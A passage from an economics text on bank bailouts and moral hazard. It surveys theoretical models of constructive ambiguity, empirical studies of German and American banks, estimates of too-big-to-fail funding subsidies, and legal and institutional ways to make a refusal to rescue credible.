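Eijffinger and Nijskens also find that a rescue is more likely when the bank pays a heavier penalty for it. The base example, in which a bailout costs the owners nothing, suggests why. If a bailout instead cost them 10 billion, and we ignore the lenders, the owners would stay careful until the chance of a rescue reached 75 percent. A lottery just below that level would cost society only 1.1 billion a year. With a penalty above 12.5 billion, the government could rescue the firm every time without making it reckless. A stiff penalty can therefore provide much of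 the discipline that ambiguity is meant to provide. In their model, a regulator who worries more about bank failures also rescues more often, and they conclude that ambiguity does not entirely eliminate forbearance.

### When the authority really does not know

In *Uncertainty as Commitment*, Nosal and Ordoñez (2013) show how a government's uncertainty can restrain banks even without a promise not to bail them out. In their model, when a bank gets into trouble, officials often cannot tell whether it is the only one or the first of many. A healthy bank can take over a single troubled bank without public money, but if many are in trouble, only the government can help.

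The earlier example of two firms shows why officials might wait. A failure there costs society 20 billion if the other firm survives to buy the failed one and 100 if both fail, while a rescue costs 40 per firm. Now suppose the government has to decide about the first firm before it knows whether the second is also in trouble. Its total costs, in billions, are

| | Only the first firm is in trouble | Both firms are in trouble |
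|---|---|---|
| Rescue the first firm at once | 40 | 80 |
| Let it fail, and rescue the second if necessary | 20 | 140 |

When the government sees one firm in trouble, waiting is cheaper if the chance that the other is also in trouble is below 25 percent. Suppose that in any year, a given firm has a 4 percent chance of getting into trouble alone and a 1 percent chance of getting into trouble together with the other. If the first firm is in trouble, there is a one in five chance that the second is too. The government therefore lets the first firm fail, even though it has not promised to, because waiting is cheaper given what it knows.

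In the simplest version of Nosal and Ordoñez's model, the government waits if

$$\frac{P_2}{P_1+P_2}<1-\frac{x}{y-\hat{x}}$$

Here *P₁* is the chance that a given bank is in trouble alone and *P₂* the chance that both banks are. The left side is therefore the chance that both banks are in trouble, given that one is. On the right, *y* is society's gain when a healthy bank saves the failing one, and *x* is the smaller gain when the government does. The last term, *x̂*, is the effect of giving public money to a healthy bank, which is negative. Any rescue in the model is open to all banks, so a hasty one wastes money on those that do not need it.

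The government lets the first bank in distress fail and rescues the second, so the banks compete to be safe, which works against herding. The bank with less cash gets into distress first, and if both hold the same amount, each has an even chance of being first. A bank that holds slightly more than its rival is sure to be second, so each keeps adding to its reserves until both have enough to get through a crisis unaided. The government then never has to rescue anyone, and the result is the same as if it had been able to commit itself.

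The result depends on the government starting out fairly optimistic. If the chance of joint trouble in the example were 2 percent instead of 1, the first firm's distress would mean a one in three chance that the second was in trouble too, and the government would rescue the first at once. Firms that already share most of their risks could therefore expect the government to rescue even the first of them to fail.

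In May 1984, regulators rescued Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest American bank. William Isaac, the chairman of the FDIC, explained that his staff had estimated from "the sparse numbers we had at hand" that its collapse might threaten or bring down more than 2,000 banks. Nosal and Ordoñez cite the case to show that governments decide about bailouts with little information, but here the lack of information led to a rescue. The FDIC's history reports that the staff of the House Banking Committee later thought the regulators had overstated other banks' exposure by ignoring deposit insurance and what creditors would recover from Continental's assets. Isaac replied that small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion and that a number of them would have failed.

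The failure of Lehman Brothers fits the theory better. Nosal and Ordoñez attribute the decision to let it fail partly to uncertainty about the underlying problem and to the hope that the financial system would recover without costly public help. They do not show that banks held extra cash beforehand for fear of being the first to fail.

Nosal and Ordoñez discuss conditions that weaken or strengthen the effect. If chance also affects how much cash a bank has left in a crisis, holding slightly more than a rival no longer guarantees that the rival will get into trouble first. Banks then take more risk than is best, though less than if they were sure of a rescue. The effect can also weaken when banks insure each other against their individual losses. A bank with a problem of its own then lasts longer, so the government can infer from the timing of its distress whether the trouble is general.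 Having more banks strengthens the effect, because it is more likely that one of them can buy the first to fail.

One very large bank can undo the incentive for banks to be safer than one another. Nobody can buy such a bank, so the government must rescue it even if it is the first to get into trouble. The large bank therefore has no reason to be safer than the others, and the smaller banks can take nearly as much risk as it does, as long as they stay slightly safer.

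The government in the model also cannot keep a bank operating with small loans while it investigates. Nosal and Ordoñez think this assumption is realistic for financial firms that depend on overnight borrowing, but less so for carmakers and airlines, which governments have rescued more gradually. A firm that can survive on a small loan has less to fear from being the first to need rescue.

### Buying time to find out

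If officials' ignorance can restrain banks, helping officials learn more might do harm. Santos and Suarez (2013) examine this possibility in *The Role of Liquidity Standards in Optimal Lending of Last Resort Policies*. A bank that must hold more liquid assets can survive a run for longer, which gives the lender of last resort time to find out how much damage the bank's failure would do.

In their numerical example, a bank in trouble is worth 50 if it stays open and 80 if it closes at once. There is a 20 percent chance that closing it would damage the rest of the economy, at a cost of 170. Without further information, the lender of last resort expects closure to bring a gain of 30 but cause damage of 34, so it keeps the bank open. If the lender has time to investigate, it finds in four cases out of five that closure would be harmless, and closes the bank. The bankers value their control of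 the bank, so they take more care when they expect an investigation.

If the possible damage were 100 instead of 170, the expected damage would be only 20. The lender of last resort would then close the bank if it didn't investigate, but would rescue it in one case out of five if it did. Liquidity standards would make the bankers less careful. So officials' ignorance makes bankers more careful only when officials who know nothing more would let the bank fail. The same is true in Nosal and Ordoñez's model, where the government waits because it thinks the first failure is probably isolated.

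Santos and Suarez then allow the lender of last resort to commit to refusing some rescues that it would later want to make. Such ambiguity makes society worse off if the banks' failure would probably be harmless and the liquidity standards are already well chosen. An authority that wanted to rescue these banks less often could relax the standards instead, which would leave it less informed and save the banks money.

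Ambiguity may help with banks whose failure would probably do serious damage. If the possible damage is 170, closing a bank without further information leaves society only 4 worse off on average than keeping it open, so refusing some rescues to make bankers more careful is worthwhile. If the possible damage is 300, each refusal leaves society 30 worse off on average, and ambiguity no longer helps. Ambiguity is therefore useful mainly where rescue and refusal lead to similar losses. Santos and Suarez call the necessary commitment "quite tricky" to achieve, because a law can forbid or require support more easily than it can require refusal in, for example, one case out of five.

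### When banks and depositors guess differently

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees on the odds of a rescue. When a policy is vague, bankers and depositors may judge those odds differently, even if they have the same information about the economy. Vinogradov (2010) argues in *Destructive Effects of Constructive Ambiguity in Risky Times* that such disagreement can stop worthwhile investment.

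In his model, banks invest depositors' money, and a failing bank's owners bear a share of the shortfall that may depend on whether the regulator closes the bank or rescues it. Suppose a bank can invest 100 in a project that is equally likely to return 130 or 80. The average return, 105, is better than that of a safe investment that returns 100. Depositors who expect the regulator to close a failing bank ask for 120, since they will get only 80 half the time. Depositors who are sure of a rescue accept 100. Suppose also that the owners must pay a fifth of the shortfall if the regulator closes the bank and all of it if the regulator rescues it.

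If everyone expects closure, the bankers earn 10 in good times and pay 8 in bad times, an average gain of 1. If everyone expects a rescue, they earn 30 or pay 20, an average gain of 5. They invest in either case. But if the depositors expect closure and the bankers expect a rescue, the bankers earn only 10 in good times and pay 40 in bad times, an average loss of 15, so they do not invest. Each group fears the outcome that is worse for itself. These different expectations prevent a deal, whereas in diplomacy two sides can sign an agreement because they read it differently.

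Vinogradov finds that this happens when the economy as a whole is risky, and suggests it is one reason banks lent so little of the money that central banks supplied in the financial crisis. He proposes tying rescues to public economic indicators, so that bankers and depositors form the same expectations. In 2006 he had argued that regulators who choose rescues at random should tell the public the odds. Both proposals keep the outcome uncertain but make the policy clear. However, his 2010 model leaves out moral hazard, so it can show the harm vagueness does but not whether the extra care it encourages outweighs that harm.

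A sudden increase in doubt about bailouts may do more harm than doubt that was there all along. *Bailout Uncertainty in a Microfounded General Equilibrium Model of the Financial System* treats Lehman's collapse as an event that made lenders take seriously outcomes they had previously ruled out. In the model, an unexpected rise in this uncertainty raises interest rates and defaults, and may stop lending altogether. Low uncertainty beforehand encourages borrowing, which makes the later shock worse. An authority that rescues every firm for years and then unexpectedly refuses one may therefore face both the risk-taking that a guarantee encourages and a panic among lenders when it disappears. Bagehot made a similar complaint about the Bank of England, arguing that people should not have to discover its policy during a panic.

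### Whom the vagueness favours

Critics also complain that vagueness amounts to a guarantee for the largest banks, since everyone expects the authorities to save them, and leaves only small banks in doubt. American practice in the 1980s supported this complaint. The FDIC's history acknowledges that when uninsured depositors lost money, it was mostly at smaller banks. From 1986 to 1991, banks where only insured depositors were sure of full repayment had average assets of about $65 million, compared with about $200 million for those where the FDIC also protected uninsured depositors. This difference gave people with large deposits a reason to move them to large banks.

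The FDIC had tried to make depositors more careful. In 1983 and 1984 it resolved 13 banks by "modified payoff", which gave uninsured depositors only part of their money, based on what it expected to recover from the bank's assets. Most of these cases came in March and April 1984, just before Continental got into trouble. The FDIC hoped to extend the method to banks of every size, but it then promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and creditors, which effectively ended the experiment.

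Large banks were treated better partly because their failures could do more damage and healthy banks were keener to buy them, but officials' discretion also worked against small banks. In 1991 Congress required the FDIC to use the cheapest method of dealing with a failed bank, with an exception for threats to the whole financial system. The share of failures and assisted rescues in which uninsured depositors went unprotected rose from 19 percent in 1986–91 to 62 percent in 1992–94. No very large bank failed in those later years, so the figures do not show whether the rule would have bound the authorities in such a failure, where it mattered most.

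In September 1984, four months after Continental's rescue, Comptroller of the Currency C. Todd Conover told Congress that regulators could not close any of the eleven largest banks and pay off only the insured depositors, though he said he would have preferred otherwise. His statement made the favoured treatment of these banks almost explicit. The Milken Institute's *The Big Keep Getting Bigger* recounts that the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the government would not currently allow any of the eleven to fail. This went further than Conover's statement, since a bank can fail and its shareholders lose their money even if every depositor is repaid.

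O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, used the announcement to measure the value of a guarantee. After adjusting for wider market movements, they found that shares in banks investors believed were protected rose by an average of 1.3 percent, while shares in the excluded banks fell. The effect varied with a bank's solvency as well as its size.

Both movements suggest that investors had been unsure before. If they had been certain that the government would save the largest banks, the news should not have raised those banks' shares. The fall in the other banks' shares suggests that investors had thought those banks might be rescued too. In the base example, owners who see a 37 percent chance of a bailout are careful and earn about 9.55 billion a year. If the government guarantees their firm, they become reckless and earn 10.8 billion. If it rules out a rescue and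 they believe it, they earn 9.4 billion. The listed firm therefore gains far more than the unlisted firm loses, and the listed firm's cost to society rises from about 1.56 billion a year to 4 billion.

The excluded banks' real losses may also have come from having to compete for large deposits with banks that now seemed completely safe, which would have hurt them even if nobody had ever expected the government to rescue them. Continental's rescue had probably already removed much of the doubt about the largest banks, so the rise in September may understate what the guarantee was worth. Share prices reflect what owners expected to gain, but not whether the protected banks later took more risk.

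O'Hara and Shaw also found that investors responded to the policy suggested by the *Wall Street Journal* rather than the one the Comptroller had intended. The newspaper's version covered some banks that his office did not regulate.

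## What studies of banks have measured

O'Hara and Shaw found from share prices in 1984 that investors valued a guarantee, but could not tell from them whether the protected banks then took more risk. That is hard to measure, partly because nobody can observe what a banker expects the authorities to do. A bank also has to be in trouble before anyone can rescue it, so rescued banks will look riskier than others even if none of them counted on help. Comparing large banks with small ones has a similar flaw, because large banks also differ in their customers and assets.

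Researchers look for something that changes a bank's chance of rescue but has no other effect on the risks it takes. Three well-known studies use local politics in Germany, a European legal ruling, and the US government's decisions on applications for rescue money.

### German banks and their rescue funds

*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) studies German banks from 1995 to 2006. These banks belong to associations whose insurance funds can put capital into a failing member. A failing bank that receives no capital usually merges with a healthier one. An earlier working paper by Dam and Koetter, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), reports that about 8 percent of the country's 3,517 banks were in distress in an average year, and that roughly three-quarters of those received capital.

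They estimate two equations:

$$b=\Phi(X\alpha+Z\beta),\qquad p=\Phi(\gamma b+X\kappa)$$

Here *b* is the chance that a bank in distress receives capital, and *p* is the chance that a bank gets into distress. *X* describes the bank and the local economy. *Z* describes circumstances that affect rescues but should not affect risk, such as a state election. Φ turns a score into a probability, as *N* did in Merton's formula, and α, β, γ and κ are the weights to be estimated. The first equation is estimated using only the banks that got into distress, but it gives a predicted *b* for every bank, which the second equation uses. If γ is positive, banks that are more likely to be rescued get into distress more often than similar banks that are less likely to be.

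Rescues were less likely around state elections and more likely in states where they had been common the year before. When the expected chance of rescue rose by two standard deviations (in the working paper, from about 38 percent to about 89 percent), the chance of distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

The main weakness is that the same institutions influence both the distress rate and the rescue rate. In the savings bank sector, an association's board votes on whether a member is in distress, and the association's fund then pays for the rescue. A generous association might declare distress sooner, which would raise both rates even if no bank took more risk. Banks with better odds of rescue also had more bad loans and more exposure to changes in interest rates, which is some reassurance because neither depends on a vote. However, their core capital ratios were no different. Dam and Koetter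 also found no effect among publicly incorporated banks, but these made up only about 4 percent of the sample.

The rescue money came from the banks' own funds, so these were not bailouts in the strict sense. The study measures how banks behave when they expect a rescue, whoever pays for it.

The effect was smaller where supervisors had acted against a bank's managers, for instance by limiting their responsibilities, and where they had imposed fines. Warnings, which supervisors used more often, made no difference. The result for fines held for most other measures of risk, but the result for action against managers did not.

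### Savings banks that lost a guarantee

Germany's savings banks belong to local governments, and until 2001 the state guaranteed their debts. Commercial banks complained that this gave the savings banks an unfair advantage. In July 2001, after a lawsuit, the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantee, though the banks could still issue some guaranteed debt until July 2005. The change makes a cleaner test than most, because no financial crisis prompted it and the banks were too small for anyone to think the government would have to save them anyway.

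*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compared 452 savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. It found that the savings banks reduced risk by cutting off their riskiest borrowers. The 2012 working paper used the accounts of about 88,000 business customers and found that, after the ruling, the average borrower's credit score improved by 7.7 percent and the average loan shrank by 17.5 percent. Borrowers paid 88 basis points more in interest relative to government bonds, even though they were safer.

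Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which might have made every bank more cautious. The other banks provide a check on this, but Gropp and colleagues had no data on those banks' customers. They therefore used each bank's own accounts to calculate a z-score:

$$z=\frac{\text{average return on assets}+\text{capital ratio}}{\text{standard deviation of return on assets}}$$

A bank's z-score is the number of standard deviations its returns would have to fall below their average to wipe out its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank.

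| | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings banks, logarithm of z-score | 3.18 | 3.68 |
| Other banks, logarithm of z-score | 4.26 | 3.62 |
| Savings banks, standard deviation of returns | 0.23% | 0.16% |
| Other banks, standard deviation of returns | 0.14% | 0.29% |

The savings banks' z-score improved by 1.14 relative to the other banks, but more than half of this came from the other banks becoming riskier. The comparison attributes the whole 1.14 to the reform, which is right only if the savings banks would otherwise have deteriorated just as much. Gropp and colleagues could not test this with the z-score, because each score requires several years of data. The other banks may also have taken on borrowers that the savings banks turned away, which would mean that some of the risk moved instead of disappearing. The savings banks' own improvement is more convincing, because it came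 during a recession that should have made their borrowers look worse.

The evidence from bond prices is weaker. In the weeks after the ruling, the average spread of savings banks' bond yields over risk-free bonds rose from 45 to 51 basis points, while other banks' spreads barely changed. But debts from before the ruling kept their guarantee, so it is not obvious why these bonds should have become riskier.

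*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same reform, that savings banks took more risk. It attributes their higher borrowing costs to the Landesbanken, the large regional banks that savings banks partly own, which had also lost their guarantees. On this explanation, the savings banks took more risk because they had less valuable futures to protect, the reverse of the value effect. Christa Hainz, of Germany's ifo Institute, also describes lower credit ratings, a loss of franchise value and higher funding costs at the Landesbanken. However, Gropp and colleagues found safer borrowers at savings banks whose Landesbank had suffered a larger downgrade. This counts against the paper's explanation, although those savings banks may already have had safer borrowers before the reform. The evidence from borrowers' accounts favours a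 fall in risk, but the disagreement over whether risk rose or fell is a reason not to rely on this reform alone.

### American banks that applied for capital

The largest part of the American rescue fund of 2008 was the Capital Purchase Program, through which the Treasury invested $205 billion in 707 financial institutions. Banks had to apply for the money. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compares the applicants that the government approved with those it refused.

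In a 2012 working paper, Duchin and Sosyura searched the public filings of 521 financial firms and found that 416 had applied for government aid and that the government had approved 329. Approved banks did not lend noticeably more than refused banks in a similar financial condition, but they lent to riskier customers. Relative to refused banks, they became 4.9 percentage points more likely to grant mortgages that were large for the borrower's income, and the average yield on their loans, a sign of risk, rose by 23.1 percent.

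The approved banks' capital ratios improved by 13.6 percent relative to those of refused banks, but their estimated default risk rose by 21.4 percent. Regulators' ratios did not reflect the added risk because the banks mostly moved into riskier assets within the same regulatory class. A regulator relying on those ratios would have concluded that the approved banks had become safer.

The government did not choose banks at random, and it may have approved those whose risk was about to rise anyway. Duchin and Sosyura try to address this by using banks' local connections to members of the House finance committees, which affected approval but presumably not lending. They also found a similar increase in risk at the 51 firms that won approval but never took the money, so the capital itself cannot be the whole explanation. Banks may have taken approval as a sign that the government would help them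 again, which is how moral hazard would work.

The comparison may still overstate how much riskier the approved banks became. A refused bank had reason to be careful because it had less capital and had learned that the government would probably not rescue it. The share of risky mortgages in new lending fell at the refused banks while it rose at the approved ones. The main sample excludes the seventeen largest firms, which the authorities had treated differently, but Duchin and Sosyura got similar results when they included them. They followed the banks only until the end of 2010, so the change might have been temporary.

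A study by Del Viva and co-authors covers a longer period, from 1980 to 2014. *Risky business*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, reports their finding that bailouts encourage rescued banks to take lottery-like gambles, with a small chance of a very large gain.

### When rescues reduce risk

Duchin and Sosyura describe a 2012 study by Berger, Bouwman, Kick and Schaeck, who found that German banks generally took less risk after the authorities forced them to accept capital. The effect disappeared during financial crises. The German authorities imposed capital on the weakest 7 percent of banks and then watched them closely, whereas approval for support in America implied that a bank was healthy or important enough to deserve it.

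Dam and Koetter's results for Germany are compatible with this. Banks may take more risk before a rescue because they expect one, and less afterwards because the rescuer is supervising them. A study that only follows banks after a rescue could therefore find that bailouts reduce risk, even if expecting a bailout had caused the banks' trouble in the first place.

Refusing to rescue Lehman seems to have made banks more cautious only briefly. *Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, a study of many countries, found that this caution faded once it was clear how much damage the collapse had done to the financial system. Investors and banks presumably concluded that governments would not want another such collapse.

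### How researchers infer a guarantee from prices

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing in a year, and its lenders would lose 60 percent of their money if nobody rescued it. They need 1.2 percent a year, or 120 basis points, to cover the expected loss. If they charge only 80, they may be counting on a rescue one time in three. In general,

$$s=(1-b)\,p\,L$$

where *s* is the extra interest that lenders charge for risk, *b* is the chance of a rescue that protects them, *p* is the chance of failure, and *L* is the share of their money they would lose without a rescue. Anyone can look up *s*, but *p* and *L* are estimates, and any error in them ends up in *b*. Lenders also want some reward for bearing risk, so the *b* that prices imply may differ from what they actually believe.

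Researchers approach the problem in three ways:

- **Bond spreads.** They compare what large and small banks of similar risk pay to borrow. The difference may include other advantages of size, since investors can usually sell a large bank's bonds more easily.
- **Credit ratings.** Rating agencies often judge a bank twice, once on its own strength and once including the help they expect it to receive. The gap between the two ratings, converted into interest, gives the value of the support. This measures the agency's opinion, which lenders may not share.
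- **Default insurance.** A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, and its yearly price is a measure of *s*. Researchers compare it with a fair price, which they can calculate from the bank's share price and debts with an option formula like Merton's, or estimate from its accounts. If the calculation is wrong, the guarantee will be too.

*Do "Too-Big-to-Fail" Banks Take On More Risk?* (2014) uses a rating that reflects only the government support a bank can expect. When that rating rose by one notch, the bank's share of bad loans later rose by about 0.2 percentage points, or 8 percent for the average bank, and the increase was still present two years later. However, an agency might raise the rating because a bank has become larger or more complicated, and those changes could lead to bad loans for reasons unrelated to expected support.

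### Estimates from the crisis years

Elliott (2014) argues in *Implicit Subsidies for Very Large Banks* that the case for breaking up or penalising the largest banks depends heavily on the size of their funding advantage. The International Monetary Fund examined the size of this advantage in a chapter of its *Global Financial Stability Report* (2014). The IMF's summary of the chapter, *Big Banks Benefit From Government Subsidies* (2014), estimates that in 2012 the subsidy to the most important banks was worth as much as $300 billion in the euro area and $70 billion in the United States.

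These are the top ends of wide ranges. *The Too Big to Fail Advantage* (2014), by the American group Independent Women, quotes the IMF's estimates for 2013 in basis points: at least 15 in the United States, 20 to 60 in Britain, 25 to 60 in Japan and 60 to 90 in the euro area. Small errors in these rates change the totals a lot. If banks owe $10 trillion between them, an error of 10 basis points changes the total by $10 billion a year.

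Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton used American bond prices to measure how much more a firm pays to borrow when it becomes riskier. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to charge risky banks more than safe ones. An early version of their paper, *The End of Market Discipline?*, found that spreads rose with risk at most financial institutions but not at the largest. It estimated that the largest institutions' funding advantage averaged 28 basis points from 1990 to 2010 and peaked above 120 in 2009.

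Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016) found that spreads responded less to risk at large financial firms than at small ones. Outside finance, large firms' spreads responded to risk as much as small firms' did, which suggests that size alone does not explain the result. The weaker response at large financial firms is better evidence of an implicit guarantee than a difference in average spreads, because bonds that are easy to sell should lower a large bank's borrowing costs whether or not it is risky.

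In the 2013 version of their paper, Acharya and colleagues found that the Dodd-Frank Act had not ended expectations of support. In a later version, with bonds traded up to 2020, they found that large and small financial firms' spreads were equally sensitive to risk after 2012. They describe the earlier lack of sensitivity as consistent with expected guarantees. Investors may have needed time to believe in the Act, or the 2013 version may have come too soon after it. The period after 2012 also had no American banking crisis on the scale of 2008, so it was a weak test of whether lenders expected losses.

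### Did the reforms end the guarantee?

In slides from 2019, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu point out that American banks' debt became more expensive to insure after 2008, even though the banks held more capital, which should have made it cheaper. They attribute the increase to lenders having become less confident of a rescue.

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) examine the American banks that regulators class as globally important. They find that after the crisis, these banks paid roughly 170 percent more to borrow from professional investors than they had at the same risk of insolvency before it. According to the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, the data are default insurance prices from 2001 to 2022.

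In the formula above, if *p* and *L* stayed the same while *s* became 2.7 times as large, then 1 − *b* must have grown by the same factor. If lenders now saw no chance of a rescue, they must have put the chance at about 63 percent before the crisis. If they still saw a 40 percent chance, they must have put it at about 78 percent before. The change in prices therefore suggests that lenders came to see a rescue as much less likely, but it does not show how likely they still thought one was. Part of the increase in *s* could also have come from a higher *L*, if lenders expected to lose more in a failure without a rescue, or from a greater dislike of risk after the crisis.

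Other estimates of the fall are smaller. Hett and Schmidt (2017), in *Bank rescues and bailout expectations*, compared movements in banks' share prices and credit spreads. They found that expectations of a bailout peaked after the rescues that followed Lehman's failure, and returned to their pre-crisis level once the Dodd-Frank reforms were under way. On that evidence, the reforms reversed the crisis's effect on expectations but did not remove the guarantee that existed before it.

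The Financial Stability Board (2021), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, concluded that reforms around the world had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk, though some gaps remained. It noted that market indicators of moral hazard had improved. However, the Board had helped to promote the reforms it was judging, and much besides regulation changed in the decade after the crisis. Martin Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, disputed the draft of the evaluation and argued that too-big-to-fail "is still with us".

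*Effects of the EU Resolution Framework on Moral Hazard and Market Discipline* reports that banks that had been likely to receive bailouts cut their risk more than other banks did after the euro area created a central system for dealing with failing banks.

### A guarantee as strong as the government behind it

The newest European estimate suggests that a substantial guarantee survives. Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, studied the price of insurance against default for 32 large banks in 13 countries from 2008 to 2024. For banks with assets worth more than half of their home country's annual output, this insurance cost about 31.5 percent less than for comparable banks, which lowered its average price from roughly 110 basis points to 75.

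Deen and Dimitrov compare banks with each other, so 31.5 percent is the extra chance of rescue that comes with size. A large bank's full chance of rescue is higher if lenders expect some help for smaller banks too. The raw difference in prices between the two groups was 75 percent, and more than half of it disappeared once Deen and Dimitrov allowed for the banks' finances and location.

Banks officially designated as globally important got no measurable discount for that status. They pay less on average, but mostly because they tend to be in countries with strong public finances. Lenders seem to care more about whether a bank is large relative to the government that would have to save it. The discount also shrinks when that government looks weak. In one version of the estimates, it is about 28 percent if insuring the government's debt costs 22 basis points a year, but only 13 percent if it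 costs 69. This pattern is less certain when Deen and Dimitrov allow for changes common to all of Europe, though it holds when they follow individual banks over time.

Since the crisis, large banks' saving in basis points has fallen along with all banks' borrowing costs, but it has not fallen as a share of those costs. The result depends on the size threshold for a large bank. Deen and Dimitrov find no discount when they set the threshold at assets of 10 percent of national output. At 80 percent, the discount is smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample has only 32 banks, so reclassifying a few near the threshold could change the result considerably.

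A Swiss estimate also points to a large remaining subsidy. In *Pricing liquidity support*, Isch-Taudien, Monnet and Niepelt calculate that lenders' expectation of a rescue saved UBS, the country's largest bank, at least $2.9 billion in 2022. Niepelt, Monnet and Taudien (2025) explain in *Liquidity Crisis Support made in Switzerland and the Too-big-to-fail Subsidy* that they used a standard credit model derived from Merton's, with cautious assumptions about how much the bank's assets might fluctuate and how much lenders would recover. The figure depends on those assumptions and covers only one bank in one year.

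### Direction, size and conditions

On balance, the evidence supports the theory's central prediction that banks take more risk when they expect a rescue, but the increase is moderate. Dam and Koetter's estimate implies that a bank becomes about 40 percent more likely to get into distress when a rescue goes from fairly unlikely to very likely. The same change makes failure five times as likely in the base example, so the example should not be used as a forecast.

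The evidence on behaviour and the evidence on prices come largely from different banks. Most of the German banks were small, and Duchin and Sosyura's main results exclude the largest American banks. The price studies concentrate on the largest banks, for which the guarantee is worth most, but a bank can borrow more cheaply without taking more risk. Banks that paid extra for mergers that made them too big to fail clearly valued the protection, but this doesn't show whether they took more risk because of it. None of these studies follows the same very large banks from a change in bailout expectations, through a change in borrowing costs, to a change in risk.

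Supervision seems to matter a good deal. Banks took less risk after a rescue when the authorities forced them to take the capital and supervised them closely. Fines weakened the effect of expecting a rescue. An expected rescue is likely to do the most harm where lenders are confident it will happen, the firm has little future profit to protect and nobody is checking its risks.

All of these studies measure financial risk, such as bad loans, volatile returns and the chance of insolvency. They do not test whether a firm that expects a rescue takes less care to avoid injuring people or damaging property.

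## Ways to make a refusal credible in banking

A bank's lenders count on a rescue when they doubt that the authorities would refuse one. Governments and economists have tried several ways to make a refusal more credible. A law, a stricter agency or a reputation for firmness may bind the authority. Bail-in debt and advance planning may limit the damage from a failure enough that nobody wants a rescue. The terms of support can also be changed so that a careless bank gains little even if the authority always steps in. By March 2023 the United States and Switzerland had adopted several of these measures, but both still intervened when large banks failed.

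### Legal bans

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed lend beyond its usual borrowers in an emergency. According to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, this lending peaked at $710 billion in November 2008 and included loans that protected the creditors of Bear Stearns and of the insurer AIG. The Fed lost nothing on them, but the public disliked them, and the Dodd-Frank Act narrowed the Fed's emergency lending power in 2010.

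The amended section allows the Federal Reserve to make emergency loans only through a programme with "broad-based eligibility". A programme does not qualify if its purpose is to help "a single and specific company" avoid bankruptcy. The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme beforehand, and the Fed must report the borrowers and terms to Congress within seven days of authorising help.

The section also bars insolvent borrowers, but a failing firm counts as solvent until it enters bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The Federal Reserve (2015) issued a rule that widened the test to cover firms that had missed payments on undisputed debts in the previous 90 days and firms that the Fed judges insolvent. The rule also requires that at least five firms be eligible for any programme. The interest rate must be above the market rate that prevails in normal times, so that borrowers leave as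 the panic fades, which is close to what Bagehot recommended.

The ban on Fed rescues of single firms restrains a firm whose risks differ from its rivals'. It has less effect on firms that take the same risks as their rivals, because the Fed may still help them all. In Bianchi's model, limiting help to general crises removes most of the moral hazard, but in Farhi and Tirole's model, the prospect of such help leads banks to fail together.

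A ban on one agency also leaves the rest of the government free to act, and a legislature can repeal it. Suppose that, in the base example, getting around a ban takes several weeks and adds 30 billion dollars of damage. A rescue then costs 70 billion instead of 40 billion, still less than the 100 billion cost of a failure, so the government still rescues the firm. If the firm foresees this and is reckless, the expected cost to society rises from 4 billion a year to 7 billion. A ban has to add more than 60 billion to the cost of a rescue to change the decision, and a weaker one only makes rescues more expensive. Jerome Powell, as Fed chairman, opposed further limits on section 13(3) because the Fed needs "to be able to respond flexibly and nimbly", as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) reports.

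Another legal restraint is the 1991 rule that requires the FDIC to use the cheapest method of resolving a failed bank. *Bank Failures: The FDIC's Systemic Risk Exception* (Research Service, 2026) describes the rule's exception for threats to the financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's must recommend using the exception, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the President. The authorities invoked it five times in 2008 and 2009, never for a bank that the FDIC had closed. They used it to guarantee part of the value of $306 billion of Citigroup's assets while the bank stayed open. Dodd-Frank then confined the exception to banks in FDIC receivership, so it can still protect depositors but can no longer keep a bank open for its owners.

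The European Union's treaty has a no-bailout clause, under which no member state is liable for another's debts, but other euro area members still lent to Greece in 2010 when it could no longer borrow from investors. The Union also has the Stability and Growth Pact, which limits governments' borrowing and provides for penalties. Dovis and Kirpalani (2018), in *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments*, find that when a central authority cannot commit itself, such limits reduce borrowing if the authority has a good reputation for keeping its word and increase borrowing if it does not. Their slides on the same work give the euro area as an example, along with Argentina, Brazil and the German states. Failing to enforce a borrowing limit may do harm by showing everyone, well before any crisis, that the authority will probably not refuse a bailout either.

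### A stricter agency

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who disliked inflation more than the public did. A government could apply the same idea to bailouts by giving the decision to an agency that counts every dollar of a rescue's cost as three. In the base example, the agency counts a rescue as costing 120 and a failure as costing 100, so it refuses. Because the agency prefers to refuse, the firm believes it will, and takes care. If a failure would cost 200 instead, the agency rescues the firm. This arrangement therefore allows a rescue in a catastrophe, which a flat ban does not.

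The government still prefers a rescue by 60 billion, so it will want to overrule the agency as soon as the firm fails. Delegation works only if the government finds it harder to take the decision back than to break an ordinary promise. American law gives no agency this independence. The Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury share the decision, and each can block the systemic risk exception. These vetoes help if one of the three thinks a rescue would cost more than a failure, but all three will approve the rescue if they agree that it would cost 40 billion and a failure 100 billion.

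### Reputation when firms are unsure

Firms often do not know whether the people who apply a rule will stick to it. Dovis and Kirpalani (2019), in *Rules without Commitment*, study how strict the rule should be in that case. Their policymaker is either committed, and always follows the rule, or an opportunist, who follows it only when that is worthwhile. A policymaker could be committed simply because opponents in the legislature would block a rescue. The policymaker's reputation, ρ, is the probability that firms assign to its being committed.

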